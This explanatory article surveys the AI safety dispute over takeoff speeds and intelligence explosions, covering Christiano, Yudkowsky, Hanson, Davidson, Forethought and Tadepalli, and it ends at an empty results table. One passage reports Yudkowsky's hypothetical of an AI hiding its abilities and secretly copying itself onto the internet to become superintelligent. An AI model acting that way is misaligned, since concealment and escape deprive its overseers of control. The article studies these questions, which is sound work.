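# How AI safety researchers disagree about takeoff before and after human-level AI

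## What "takeoff" means and how the dispute arose

In AI safety research, *takeoff* means the period in which AI goes from weak to vastly superhuman. Researchers define its start and end differently, but they disagree much more about what the world will look like during it. In February 2018 Paul Christiano, a safety researcher at OpenAI, described the dispute in his essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He wrote that the main disagreement was about what happens before anyone has superintelligent AI, and that there was much less dispute about what happens afterward. Christiano expected weaker AI to have already transformed the world by then. As he understood them, his opponents expected weaker AI to make far less difference, so that superintelligent AI would arrive in a world much like that of 2018.

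Older texts call Christiano's position "slow takeoff" and the opposing one "fast takeoff". *Gradual view* and *abrupt view* are better names, because Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be faster than any growth in the history of the world economy.

### The main terms

*Human-level AI* is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do. Many authors call it artificial general intelligence (AGI), though their definitions differ slightly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, uses the term for systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. The choice of wording can change a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that the report cites, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116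 for the full automation of labour. Part of the 69-year gap reflects a real difference between the two milestones, since full automation requires firms to deploy the machines as well as laboratories to build them.

*Superintelligence* is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. *Timelines* are forecasts of when a given level of AI will arrive, and they are separate from takeoff. Whether someone expects human-level AI in 2030 or 2070, they may think the final progress toward it will be gradual or abrupt.

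### Two ways to time a takeoff

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, defined the speed of takeoff by how long it would take to get from a human-level machine to a radically superintelligent one. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely and did not rule out a slow one. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, explains his reasoning that the rate at which a machine's intelligence improves equals the effort going into it divided by the difficulty of improving it. Bostrom expected the difficulty to fall and the effort to climb steeply once AI did much of the work itself. The guide's author laid out the argument step by step but remained unconvinced.

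Christiano defined takeoff by economic growth instead, and measured it from an earlier point. *World output* is the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. Christiano called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling would come before a two-year doubling. The definition became widely used, as *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* acknowledges even though it rejects output as a measure.

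Output that grows by a fraction *g* each year compounds like interest and doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. To double in *T* years, it must grow by a fraction 2^(1/*T*) − 1 each year.

| Time for world output to double | Yearly growth it takes |
|---|---|
| about 23 years | 3% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

The top row is close to present-day growth. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blog post on the dispute, puts the current doubling time at about 25 years. In the boom after the Second World War, the fastest sustained growth on record, the world economy grew by around 5% a year, which doubles output in about 14 years. A four-year doubling would be more than three times as fast as that, and in Christiano's scheme even faster growth follows it.

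The word "complete" in Christiano's definition means that the four-year interval must end before the one-year doubling begins. Otherwise, every possible takeoff would count as slow. Even if output stood still for years and then doubled in a single year, the four-year interval ending with that year would also contain a doubling.

Even on the careful reading, a takeoff that anyone could see coming can count as fast. If an economy grows by 5, 10, 20 and 40% in successive years and then doubles in the fifth, output rises by 94% over the first four years. That is just short of doubling, so the takeoff counts as fast. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes one way this can happen. AI improves steadily, but it starts as such a small part of the economy that total output hardly changes until AI is about to transform everything.

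History offers a rough check on how unusual a fast takeoff would be in Christiano's sense. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* applies his test to estimates of world output going back to prehistory. Before almost every doubling, output had already doubled at least once in no more than four times as many years. There are two apparent exceptions. Output doubled in the thousand years between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in as few as four thousand. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, when farming began, with no sign of a doubling in the 24,000 years before. AI Impacts warns that records for that earlier period are sparse, and any figure for Stone Age output is partly guesswork. The Industrial Revolution is not one of the exceptions, so by Christiano's test it was a slow takeoff. The gradual view therefore predicts a common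 pattern of acceleration, but at a speed far beyond any the world economy has reached.

### What "slow" and "fast" run together

The two words now cover four questions: when powerful AI will arrive, how much time will pass between one level of ability and the next, whether progress will be smooth or sudden, and whether the gains will spread widely or go to a single project. People combine their answers in many ways, and much of the literature is hard to follow because writers switch from one question to another.

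In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* (2024), Raemon argues that people confuse when takeoff happens with how smoothly it happens, and blames this for years of argument at cross purposes on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate takes place. Raemon long took "slow takeoff" to mean one that takes more calendar time. But a smooth takeoff may well reach the same level of AI sooner, because AI at each stage helps to produce the next, whereas in a sharp takeoff people apply AI seriously to AI development only towards the end. Raemon prefers the terms "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", and fears that policymakers who hear "slow" will think they have more time than they do.

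Christiano had written that slow takeoff seems to mean AI having a larger impact on the world, sooner. In a written exchange with him (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of the abrupt view, called this framing "disingenuous". The impact comes sooner relative to when superintelligence comes within reach, but that date depends on how one believes machine intelligence scales, which is part of the dispute. Yudkowsky said that, counting from the present, people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large effects later than he does. On the graph he considers correct, the slow-takeoff line starts to rise shortly before the fast-takeoff line peaks, then climbs gently and peaks later.

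His logic is right. If two forecasters both expect superintelligence in 2040, the one with the gradual view has to expect bigger effects in 2037. But if they disagree about the date, we can't tell from their views on takeoff speed alone which of them expects upheaval first. Raemon's point also holds, because it is about a mechanism that could bring the date forward, not about any group's opinions. Raemon notes that Christiano happened to expect a takeoff that was both smooth and fairly late. Christiano popularised the term, and this pairing probably helped people conflate the two ideas, though neither implies the other.

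The smoothness of progress is also separate from its speed. Researchers call a jump in a measured trend a *discontinuity* when it equals many years of progress at the earlier rate, but progress can be very quick without one. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. The article discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicts about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. He predicts significantly superhuman AI within another year. Some writers had called this kind of forecast "slow takeoff", a label Davidson considers a misnomer. On Bostrom's scale, a final step of months up to a year is a moderate takeoff.

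The question of concentration is whether one actor could gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to impose its will on everyone else. Speed affects the answer but doesn't settle it. In 2008 Yudkowsky told the economist Robin Hanson that his core argument would hold even if an AI took two years to surge ahead, rather than a week. Hanson answered that if outsiders noticed the AI after one year, they might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but hardly unheard of. By then they were arguing about secrecy and rivalry rather than the growth rate.

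### From Good to the 2021 debate

The idea underlying the dispute dates from 1965, when the British mathematician Irving John Good wrote *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. The phrase now refers to AI progress that accelerates because AI improves the making of AI. Good also believed human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. But his argument starts from a machine that already outthinks everyone, so it leaves open what the world would look like five years before that machine exists.

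Hanson and Yudkowsky debated how fast the change would be in late 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. Hanson taught economics at George Mason University and was a research associate at Bostrom's institute. Yudkowsky had co-founded the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and was a research fellow there. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts. "Foom" was the nickname for an AI that very quickly improves its own capabilities.

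Yudkowsky started from the observation that the processes and minds that produce improvements have hardly ever improved themselves. Evolution produced cats and beavers while natural selection stayed much the same, and scientists still have the same kind of brain as the first farmers. He argued that an AI that understood its own design could rewrite the part of itself that does the designing. This would achieve nothing until the AI passed some threshold of ability, after which each improvement would help it make more. He later described this scenario as "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team with a few deep insights builds a machine that outpaces the rest of the world.

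Hanson replied by imagining a company called UberTool that plans to improve its tools in private, using each generation to build the next, until it can burst out and dominate most industries. He asked what it would take for an investor to give such a plan even a tiny chance. His real precedent was Douglas Engelbart, who set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would speed up the making of better tools. Engelbart's team produced the mouse and a working hypertext system, but it did not pull ahead of other groups. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community, and he saw no reason why a small group of AI minds should escape this. Yudkowsky thought the case was not evidence against his view, because Engelbart's team fed too little of its output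 back into its own ability to improve.

Hanson and Yudkowsky had trouble agreeing on what Yudkowsky was claiming. Hanson took him to be predicting growth of about twenty orders of magnitude, or sixty doublings, in roughly a week. Yudkowsky said that did not sound right. He imagined that it would take some years of work to bring an AI to the critical point, and that the AI would then gain two to six orders of magnitude before it mastered nanotechnology, and more after that.

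Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in June 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger share of the world than the first movers in farming or industry had. Hanson opposed it. He pointed out that Edinburgh gained something from its early place in the Industrial Revolution but did not take over the world, because it needed a large economy around it and because others could copy it. He thought there was a small chance that Yudkowsky was right, and was glad that someone was working on it.

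Bostrom's book treated the question systematically in 2014. Hanson reviewed it and, according to *Superintelligence 6*, again doubted that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the whole world. He had expected the first human-level machines to be uploads, which are copies of human brains running on computers, but that forecast was becoming outdated because machine learning was advancing much faster than brain scanning. According to Astral Codex Ten, Christiano replaced him as the leading advocate of gradual takeoff.

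Hanson and Christiano made different claims about takeoff. Hanson reasoned from the growth that followed farming and industry, and expected the next great innovation to bring an economy that doubles in about a month. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether one small project could outpace everyone else. Christiano expected the economy to complete a doubling in four years before it first doubled in one year, though he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

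On 14 September 2021 Yudkowsky went through *Takeoff Speeds* passage by passage in an online chat, and afterwards he and Christiano argued directly. Christiano, who had by then left OpenAI to found a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, had described his opponents as expecting growth to jump from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. This was not Yudkowsky's view. He would argue that no four-year doubling would come before the first one-year doubling, but only if an AI consuming the solar system in a few days counted as a one-year doubling. He expected no period of 3,000% growth. He thought the economy would most likely keep growing at about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds.

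## What most safety researchers agree on: rapid progress after human-level AI

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about the years before human-level AI, but they expect much the same thing after it. AI takes over AI research, progress speeds up sharply, and machines leave human ability far behind. The reasoning is a fuller version of Good's, and it has five premises:

1. AI research is intellectual work.
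2. Human-level AI can do intellectual work, including this kind.
3. Once one such AI exists, its owners can run many copies of it at high speed.
4. More and faster research produces better AI.
5. Nothing stops the loop early.

Hardly anyone disputes that AI research consists mostly of thinking and programming, and human-level AI can do both by definition. A system that was excellent at AI research but bad at law could also start a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, so the acceleration may begin before human-level AI arrives.

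### How many researchers one AI could become

Training a large model takes far more computing than running one copy of it, so a company that has just trained one can use the same chips to run a great many copies. Tom Davidson estimated how many in *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, a 2023 article on Planned Obsolescence, a blog by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper. He used an estimate that OpenAI needed about 3 × 10^25 arithmetic operations to train its model GPT-4, and assumed that the training took four months. OpenAI's chips could therefore perform about 3 × 10^18 operations a second. GPT-4 needs roughly 10^12 operations to produce one token, which is a word or part of a word, so those chips could produce three million tokens a second. At ten tokens a second for each task, that is enough for 300,000 tasks at once.

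The number of tasks a company can run in parallel grows with each generation of models. A model ten times larger, trained on ten times as much data, takes 100 times as much computing to train but only ten times as much to run, so the company that trains it can run ten times as many tasks in parallel. Two such steps beyond GPT-4 would allow about 30 million parallel tasks. Davidson supposed that each token from this hypothetical model was equivalent to a tenth of a second of thought by an average OpenAI researcher. On that assumption, the company's research staff would in effect grow from a few hundred to tens of millions, a factor of about 100,000. The company could also run fewer AIs at higher speed, such as a million at ten times human speed instead of ten million at human speed.

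The factor of 100,000 depends heavily on how much useful work each token produces. Davidson's definition excludes systems that match an expert only by running many weaker copies for a long time. If human-level AI first arrives in that form, each hour of expert work will use more compute and the new workforce will be much smaller.

Davidson's best guess was that less than a year would pass between AI reaching expert level at AI research and AI being able to overthrow humanity easily. He was answering the blogger Scott Alexander, who was reassured by the steady progress from one GPT model to the next, and who imagined AI at the level of human genius in the 2030s and "world-killers" in the 2040s. Davidson agreed that progress had been continuous and expected it to stay so, with weaker AI speeding up research before AI reached expert level. But he thought a huge increase in research would make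 that continuous progress much faster.

A workforce 100,000 times larger would not make progress 100,000 times faster, because AI researchers test their ideas by training models, and adding researchers does not add chips. The remaining ideas may also be harder to find. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner considers both problems and the possibility that some of the work will still need people. He judges that none of these is enough to "definitively slow things down". Others are much less sure, and the premise that nothing stops the loop early is the most doubtful of the five. Mathematical models of the loop give very different results depending on how quickly research gets harder.

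### Yudkowsky's theory of reinvested thinking

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treated the question as one about returns on investment. A mind works to produce a better mind, which then works on the next improvement, and the outcome depends on how much improvement each round produces. Yudkowsky quotes a version of this idea from the philosopher David Chalmers, whose "proportionality thesis" says that an increase in a system's intelligence leads to an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

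The total gain depends heavily on how much each round of improvement returns. Suppose an AI gains ten points on some scale of ability, which allows it to find improvements worth another five, which lead to another two and a half, and so on. The gains add up to 20 points. If each round instead returned 90% of the one before, they would add up to 100. In general, a first gain of *g* leads to a total of *g* / (1 − *k*), where *k* is the fraction that each round returns. If *k* is one or more, the total has no limit.

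Yudkowsky's illustration is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. In the reactor, *k* was the average number of new neutrons each neutron led to. Fermi's team raised it to 1.0006, and the reactor's output doubled every two minutes until they shut it down. The doubling took that long only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late. If *k* had been 1.0006 without counting the late neutrons, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

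The reactor example, which Yudkowsky did not offer as evidence about AI, separates two things that determine the speed of an intelligence explosion: how much further improvement each round produces, and how long the AI must wait before it can use those gains to improve itself again. He expected an AI to prefer quick improvements, such as rewriting its own software or renting more computers, to slow ones that require new chip factories. Small gains compound quickly if they come often. An AI that improved by 0.1% every hour would be more than 6,000 times better after a year.

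The paper describes three broad possibilities:

- In an "intelligence fizzle", each further gain takes exponentially more work, so returns grow only with the logarithm of effort. If 1,000 units of work yield an improvement of 6.908, adding that improvement to the work raises the yield to just 6.915, and after that it barely moves.
- In an "intelligence combustion", returns stay slightly above one, as they have in the world economy. AI gradually takes over more of the economy's thinking, and growth gradually speeds up. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had not confirmed that the description was fair.
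- In an "intelligence explosion", returns are well above one and reinvestment is quick.

Yudkowsky's main claim was that the returns are probably large. He argued that natural selection, despite working by blind trial and error, improved the brains of human ancestors at a fairly steady rate, rather than taking ten times as long for each new step as for the last. He also thought that human brains were badly designed for science and programming, which leaves plenty of room for improvement, and he knew of no reason why progress should suddenly get harder just past the human level. From this and his 2008 point that a self-improving AI also gets better at making improvements, he concluded that such an AI would either get stuck without outside help or start improving rapidly, with only a narrow range of cases in between.

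This is a reasonable argument against an early fizzle, but it doesn't establish how fast the explosion would be. The evolutionary record shows at most that returns held up on the way to the human brain, so we can't infer from it how quickly engineers would run out of good ideas beyond that point. Yudkowsky admitted that his model made only vague, qualitative predictions. He thought the stretch between the start of sustained self-improvement and superintelligence might last anywhere from seconds to years.

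Christiano wrote in 2018 that an intelligence explosion seemed very likely to him and that he agreed with the central thesis of Yudkowsky's paper, although he disputed many of its claims and assumptions. But he expected AI that was mediocre at improving AI to come first, and to speed up progress before AI that was excellent at it arrived. In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky described a different path, which he stressed was only one possibility. An AI helps with a dozen experiments at the AI laboratory DeepMind, and its successor works on its own design. The excited staff give it ten times as much computing power, and the result is an AI general enough to realise that it should hide its abilities. It then builds a secret copy of itself elsewhere on the internet, and the copy becomes superintelligent.

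Most safety researchers therefore agree that progress would be rapid once AI does most AI research, provided nobody intervenes, but they do not agree on whether the final stretch would take days or years. Yudkowsky deliberately set aside the possibility that someone would hold the AI back. Davidson pointed out that companies could choose not to use AI to speed up AI research, and thought they would be more likely to show restraint if they made specific, verifiable commitments in advance.

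### Who stands outside the agreement

Hanson expects rapid growth, with an economy that doubles every month or so, but he disagrees about the cause. In his model of an economy run by copied human minds, growth comes from having many more workers, who are no cleverer than the people they were copied from. Yudkowsky objected that better minds matter more than additional ones, because no number of chimpanzees could do the work of a human researcher. After reading a draft, Hanson replied that every model leaves out important factors, and that leaving one out does not mean calling it negligible. That is true, but a growth estimate from such a model will be too low if better minds turn out to matter. Yudkowsky acknowledged that, from Hanson's perspective, there was plenty of data on how human minds work and none on the improved minds that Yudkowsky wanted to add.

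The best-known recent opponents are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton who published the essay *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to be profound but gradual, because AI does good or harm only when people put it to use. In a guide to the essay that September, they explained that they had written so little about self-improving AI because they do not think it will lead to superintelligence. In their view, the main obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the AI, and a better technical design can't remove them.

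Their essay contrasts self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved using data from their own driving, but this took more than two decades because testing unreliable cars at scale on public roads was unsafe. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar limits wherever AI has to learn from experiments on people or organisations, as in drug testing and economic policy. They see a different problem in AI research. The number of papers has been doubling in less than two years, but researchers concentrate on popular ideas, and a study of more than a billion citations found that new ideas have more trouble gaining attention in fields that publish more.

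The AI Futures Project is a group of forecasters who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research takes AI from roughly human level to superintelligence within a year. They replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of occasional practice, so learning to drive doesn't have to take two decades. Current AI needs far more data than people do, but they see no reason why future AI should. They also argue that slow adoption elsewhere would not slow automated AI research, because it happens inside AI companies, which face little regulation and start using new models immediately.

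The reply about AI companies is stronger than the teenager example, because most AI experiments run on computers and researchers do not have to wait for patients to recover or voters to approve. Teenagers start driving lessons with about sixteen years' experience of seeing and moving around, and learning quickly would not shorten a drug trial in which the patients need two years to respond. So the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe may delay AI's effects on medicine or transport much more than they delay the improvement of AI.

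The two sides are closer than this suggests. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025, they all agreed that "strong AGI" would not be a normal technology if anyone built and deployed it within the next decade. They defined strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans. Their conclusion follows partly from that definition. When an ordinary machine takes over a task, people move on to other tasks, but strong AGI would be better than people at those as well.

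Narayanan and Kapoor mainly doubt that a laboratory could build such a system by itself. They think it would have to learn from long use in the real world, which would limit the pace. They also expect a shortage of real-world data to hold back automated AI research, whereas *AI 2027* predicts an explosion. In their guide, they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

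Many economists do not share the expectation of rapid progress because, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, most of those who study AI's effects do not consider self-improving AI at all. When growth theorists assume that machines can do every task, many of their models produce growth of 20% a year or more. Economists and safety researchers therefore disagree partly because they make different assumptions about what AI will be able to do.

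### How widely researchers share the expectation

The evidence that most safety researchers accept the argument is mainly statements by prominent individuals, such as Christiano, Yudkowsky, Davidson and Aschenbrenner. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI able to accelerate research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. The agreement is stronger evidence because it includes leading figures on both sides of the takeoff dispute. But people who write about intelligence explosions are more likely than their colleagues to expect one, so we can't infer from their statements what share of the field agrees.

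Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed a broader group of AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. In August and September 2025, they invited 182 people, of whom 25 agreed to take part. They found seven of the 25 through papers on the subject, eight through conference workshops on topics such as self-improving models, and ten through recommendations and personal contacts, including contacts from MATS, an AI safety training programme. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and nonprofits.

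The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewer's definition of an intelligence explosion included a point at which the process no longer needs people. Participants said whether they expected an intelligence explosion, what might prevent it, what evidence would change their minds and how much it worried them.

Twenty of the 25 participants named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Seventeen described a similar path towards it, in which AI first becomes very good at programming, then handles parts of research projects, and finally runs whole projects alone. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 expressed some doubt about explosive growth because of technical constraints.

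Eleven participants mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. One doctoral student argued that nobody can tell in advance which idea will transform the field, not even experts with decades of experience. Two participants thought that AI could easily produce plenty of ideas, but that sorting the good from the bad would be hard. Poor judgement would make a shortage of chips more serious, because the AI would have to test more bad ideas to find a good one. A researcher at a leading company was more optimistic, and thought that once models could reliably evaluate their own answers, progress would no longer have to wait for people.

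Of the 20 participants with a clear view, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for their own use, and a fifth expected them to release the models publicly. If companies keep them to themselves, outsiders may see little of the acceleration while it is happening.

These numbers are a better guide to the range of opinion than to how common each opinion is. Only 14% of those invited took part, and people uninterested in the subject had the least reason to accept. Field and colleagues do not claim to have found a consensus. Field alone developed the categories for the answers, and the team used the AI model Claude to sort participants' positions for the charts.

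The clearest division was between companies and universities. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement. Academics more often saw major obstacles that would require new concepts, though one professor saw no reason AI couldn't do a doctoral student's work. Everyone at the companies said they regularly discussed self-improving AI with colleagues, while an academic said that raising it could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

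Each group had an explanation for the other's view. One company researcher said that people inside the labs had watched earlier objections fail one after another. The more sceptical participants replied that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they need investors. Some company researchers also noted that firm believers tend to leave universities for the companies, which could produce such a division even if working at a company changed nobody's mind.

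## How fast progress could become once AI does AI research

"Rapid" progress after human-level AI could mean superintelligence within weeks or within ten years. The speed depends mainly on whether AI's research output grows faster than the difficulty of finding the next improvement. In the simplest mathematical model, a single number determines whether progress speeds up or slows down.

### The basic model

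A company can improve its AI by buying more chips or by using better software to get more from the chips it has. Software here includes the design of the neural network, the training method, the training data and the tools around the model. A *software intelligence explosion* is an intelligence explosion driven by better software while the stock of chips stays fixed.

Let *A* be the efficiency of the software, so that when *A* doubles, the same chips do twice as much work. Let *I* be all the research effort that has gone into the software so far. The model assumes that

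*A* = *I*^*r*

The exponent *r*, the *returns to research*, is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. The model also assumes that AI does all the research, so the amount of research done each month is proportional to *A*.

Doubling *A* requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new effort as the last. But the company now has twice as many AI researchers as at the same stage of the last doubling, so the time per doubling changes by a factor of 2^(1/*r*) / 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1).

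Suppose that the first doubling takes six months.

- If *r* is 2, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the last. The second takes just over four months and the third takes three. The times add up to 1 / (1 − 0.71), or about 3.4 times the first doubling, however many doublings there are. On paper, the software becomes infinitely efficient after about 20 months.
- If *r* is 1, every doubling takes six months. This is steady exponential growth.
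- If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so the second takes a year and the third takes two.

Ten doublings would make the software about a thousand times as efficient. The time they take varies enormously with *r*.

| Returns to research (*r*) | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.59 | 15 months |
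| 2 | 0.71 | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 38 months |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 12 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | about 510 years |

Progress accelerates only if *r* is above 1, but the first ten doublings would take almost the same time with an *r* of 0.99 as with an *r* of 1.01. The length of the first doubling also matters, since halving it would halve every time in the last column. An AI company could therefore make very fast progress for a while even if *r* were somewhat below 1.

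### What past research suggests about *r*

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. If software becomes eight times as efficient (three doublings) while cumulative effort quadruples (two doublings), *r* is 1.5.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) compared how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew in several areas of machine learning and computer science, using the number of human researchers as a stand-in for effort. They concluded that software has probably improved faster than effort has grown, which puts *r* above 1. They also expect progress to jump in speed when large numbers of AIs start doing research. If *r* is above 1, progress would then accelerate from there, and they think the first AI able to do all AI research could produce dramatically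 more advanced systems within months.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists Eth and Davidson's range for *r*, 1 to 4, alongside central estimates of 1.89 for language models, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 0.83 for computer chess. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take about 21 months at the language-model estimate and about ten years at the chess estimate. All of the range around the language-model estimate, 1.07 to 3.21, is above 1, but the ranges for vision and chess extend below 1.

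Language models are the closest match to the AI in question, so the estimate for them deserves the most weight. But all these estimates come from periods when researchers had more chips every year. If some of the improvement depended on the extra chips, *r* would be lower in a software intelligence explosion, where the number of chips stays the same.

### Limits from chips and training time

Eth and Davidson examined two obstacles that the basic model leaves out: the limited supply of chips for experiments, and the months it could take to train each new generation of AI. They expect both to slow progress but think AI could partly work around them. Better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so AI might fit more experiments onto the same chips and train each new model faster than the last.

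How much automated researchers would speed up progress depends on whether extra thought can replace extra experiments. A thousand times as many researchers would mostly wait for chips if every new idea needed a large test, but they would achieve much more if careful thought could show in advance which tests were worth running. Tadepalli notes that published estimates range from no substitution between research labour and computing power to easy substitution.

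In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that progress at Anthropic had become about twice as fast, mostly because of AI. Davidson (2026) wrote in *Updates from METR report* that AI labour had produced this speed-up without running into a shortage of chips, which rules out the strongest claims that such a shortage would limit progress. But he had always found it more plausible that the limit would appear later, and a twofold speed-up does not rule that out. He made a "moderate" update towards an intelligence explosion but still considered it far from inevitable.

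Davidson also pointed out that some algorithms may work only at larger training scales. A company that could not increase its computing power would not benefit from them, so its software might improve much more slowly than past trends suggest.

Another problem is that the basic model soon leaves little time for training. With *r* at 2 and a first doubling of six months, every doubling from the seventh onward takes less than a month, and the twentieth takes about six hours. A company that discovers a better training method cannot benefit from it until it has trained an AI with it. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the time it takes to go around the feedback loop once the *generation time*, and shows that it matters more than earlier models suggest.

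The basic model treats improvement as continuous, with each small gain immediately helping to produce the next. Its curve can therefore rise towards a vertical asymptote, a date before which software efficiency passes every finite level. In reality, AI improves in steps. If each step takes at least a month, at most twelve fit in a year. Each step adds a finite amount, so the total gain after a year is finite, however large the steps are.

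A vertical asymptote is possible only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If the steps instead took one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, their total length would grow without limit, and there would be no asymptote.

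Forethought thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Some improvement loops take only seconds, such as an AI rewriting its own instructions and tools. But these loops cover a small part of what makes AI better at research, and their gains would probably run out quickly if the underlying model stayed the same. Improving the main training process takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology takes decades.

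Forethought therefore considers it plausible that progress will go through several phases. Growth would start at the pace human researchers can sustain and speed up as AI takes over the research and the generation time falls. It would then continue at a steady but much faster exponential rate, and level off as AI approaches some limit.

Growth can be extremely fast without an asymptote. If ability grew by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and so on, it would be about 310 times as great after a year. Even a constant speed-up could be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast and it then stayed at that speed, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old rate. Forethought's argument is a good reason to reject forecasts in which the last doublings take minutes, but a much weaker reason to expect the first few to take years.

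It also limits how much anyone can learn from measuring *r*. Whether growth has an asymptote depends on its whole future path, so measuring *r* for a few years can't show whether there is one. *r* might be above 1 now and fall below it later, or the reverse. Forethought suggests that governments consider requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, particularly for the main stages of training.

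### Why AI must become both more capable and more efficient

In the basic model, enough weak researchers can replace an excellent one. Tadepalli objects that this is implausible for AI research. It implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, separates two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of research tasks AI can do at all. *Efficiency* is how much work AI can do on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. A software intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough, and extra progress in one cannot make up for too little in the other.

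If AI can do only half of the tasks in AI research, the tasks left to people will soon limit progress, even if efficiency improves quickly. In Tadepalli's model, even unlimited AI labour could then raise research output only about sixfold. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the maximum would be about 370-fold. These figures assume that more work on some tasks can partly make up for less work on others. If it can't, the maximum is twofold when AI does half the tasks and tenfold when it does 90%.

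Suppose AI learns to do nearly everything but becomes no cheaper to run. A company employs 1,000 researchers and has enough chips for AI to do the work of another 1,000. The company has the equivalent of at most 2,000 researchers, however many kinds of task the AI learns, because it has to spread the same chips over more tasks.

Tadepalli calculated *r* separately for each kind of progress. For efficiency, the central estimates were that the computing needed for a fixed task fell about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading companies grew about 2.4-fold. This gives an *r* of 1.07, barely above the threshold.

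Tadepalli estimated capability using METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI completes in 50% of attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Since 2023 the time horizon has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli attributed 46% of this growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. He fitted a curve to the lengths of METR's test tasks and estimated from it that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The resulting *r* for capability is 3.45, well above the threshold.

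Because all these inputs are uncertain, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different combinations of plausible values.

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
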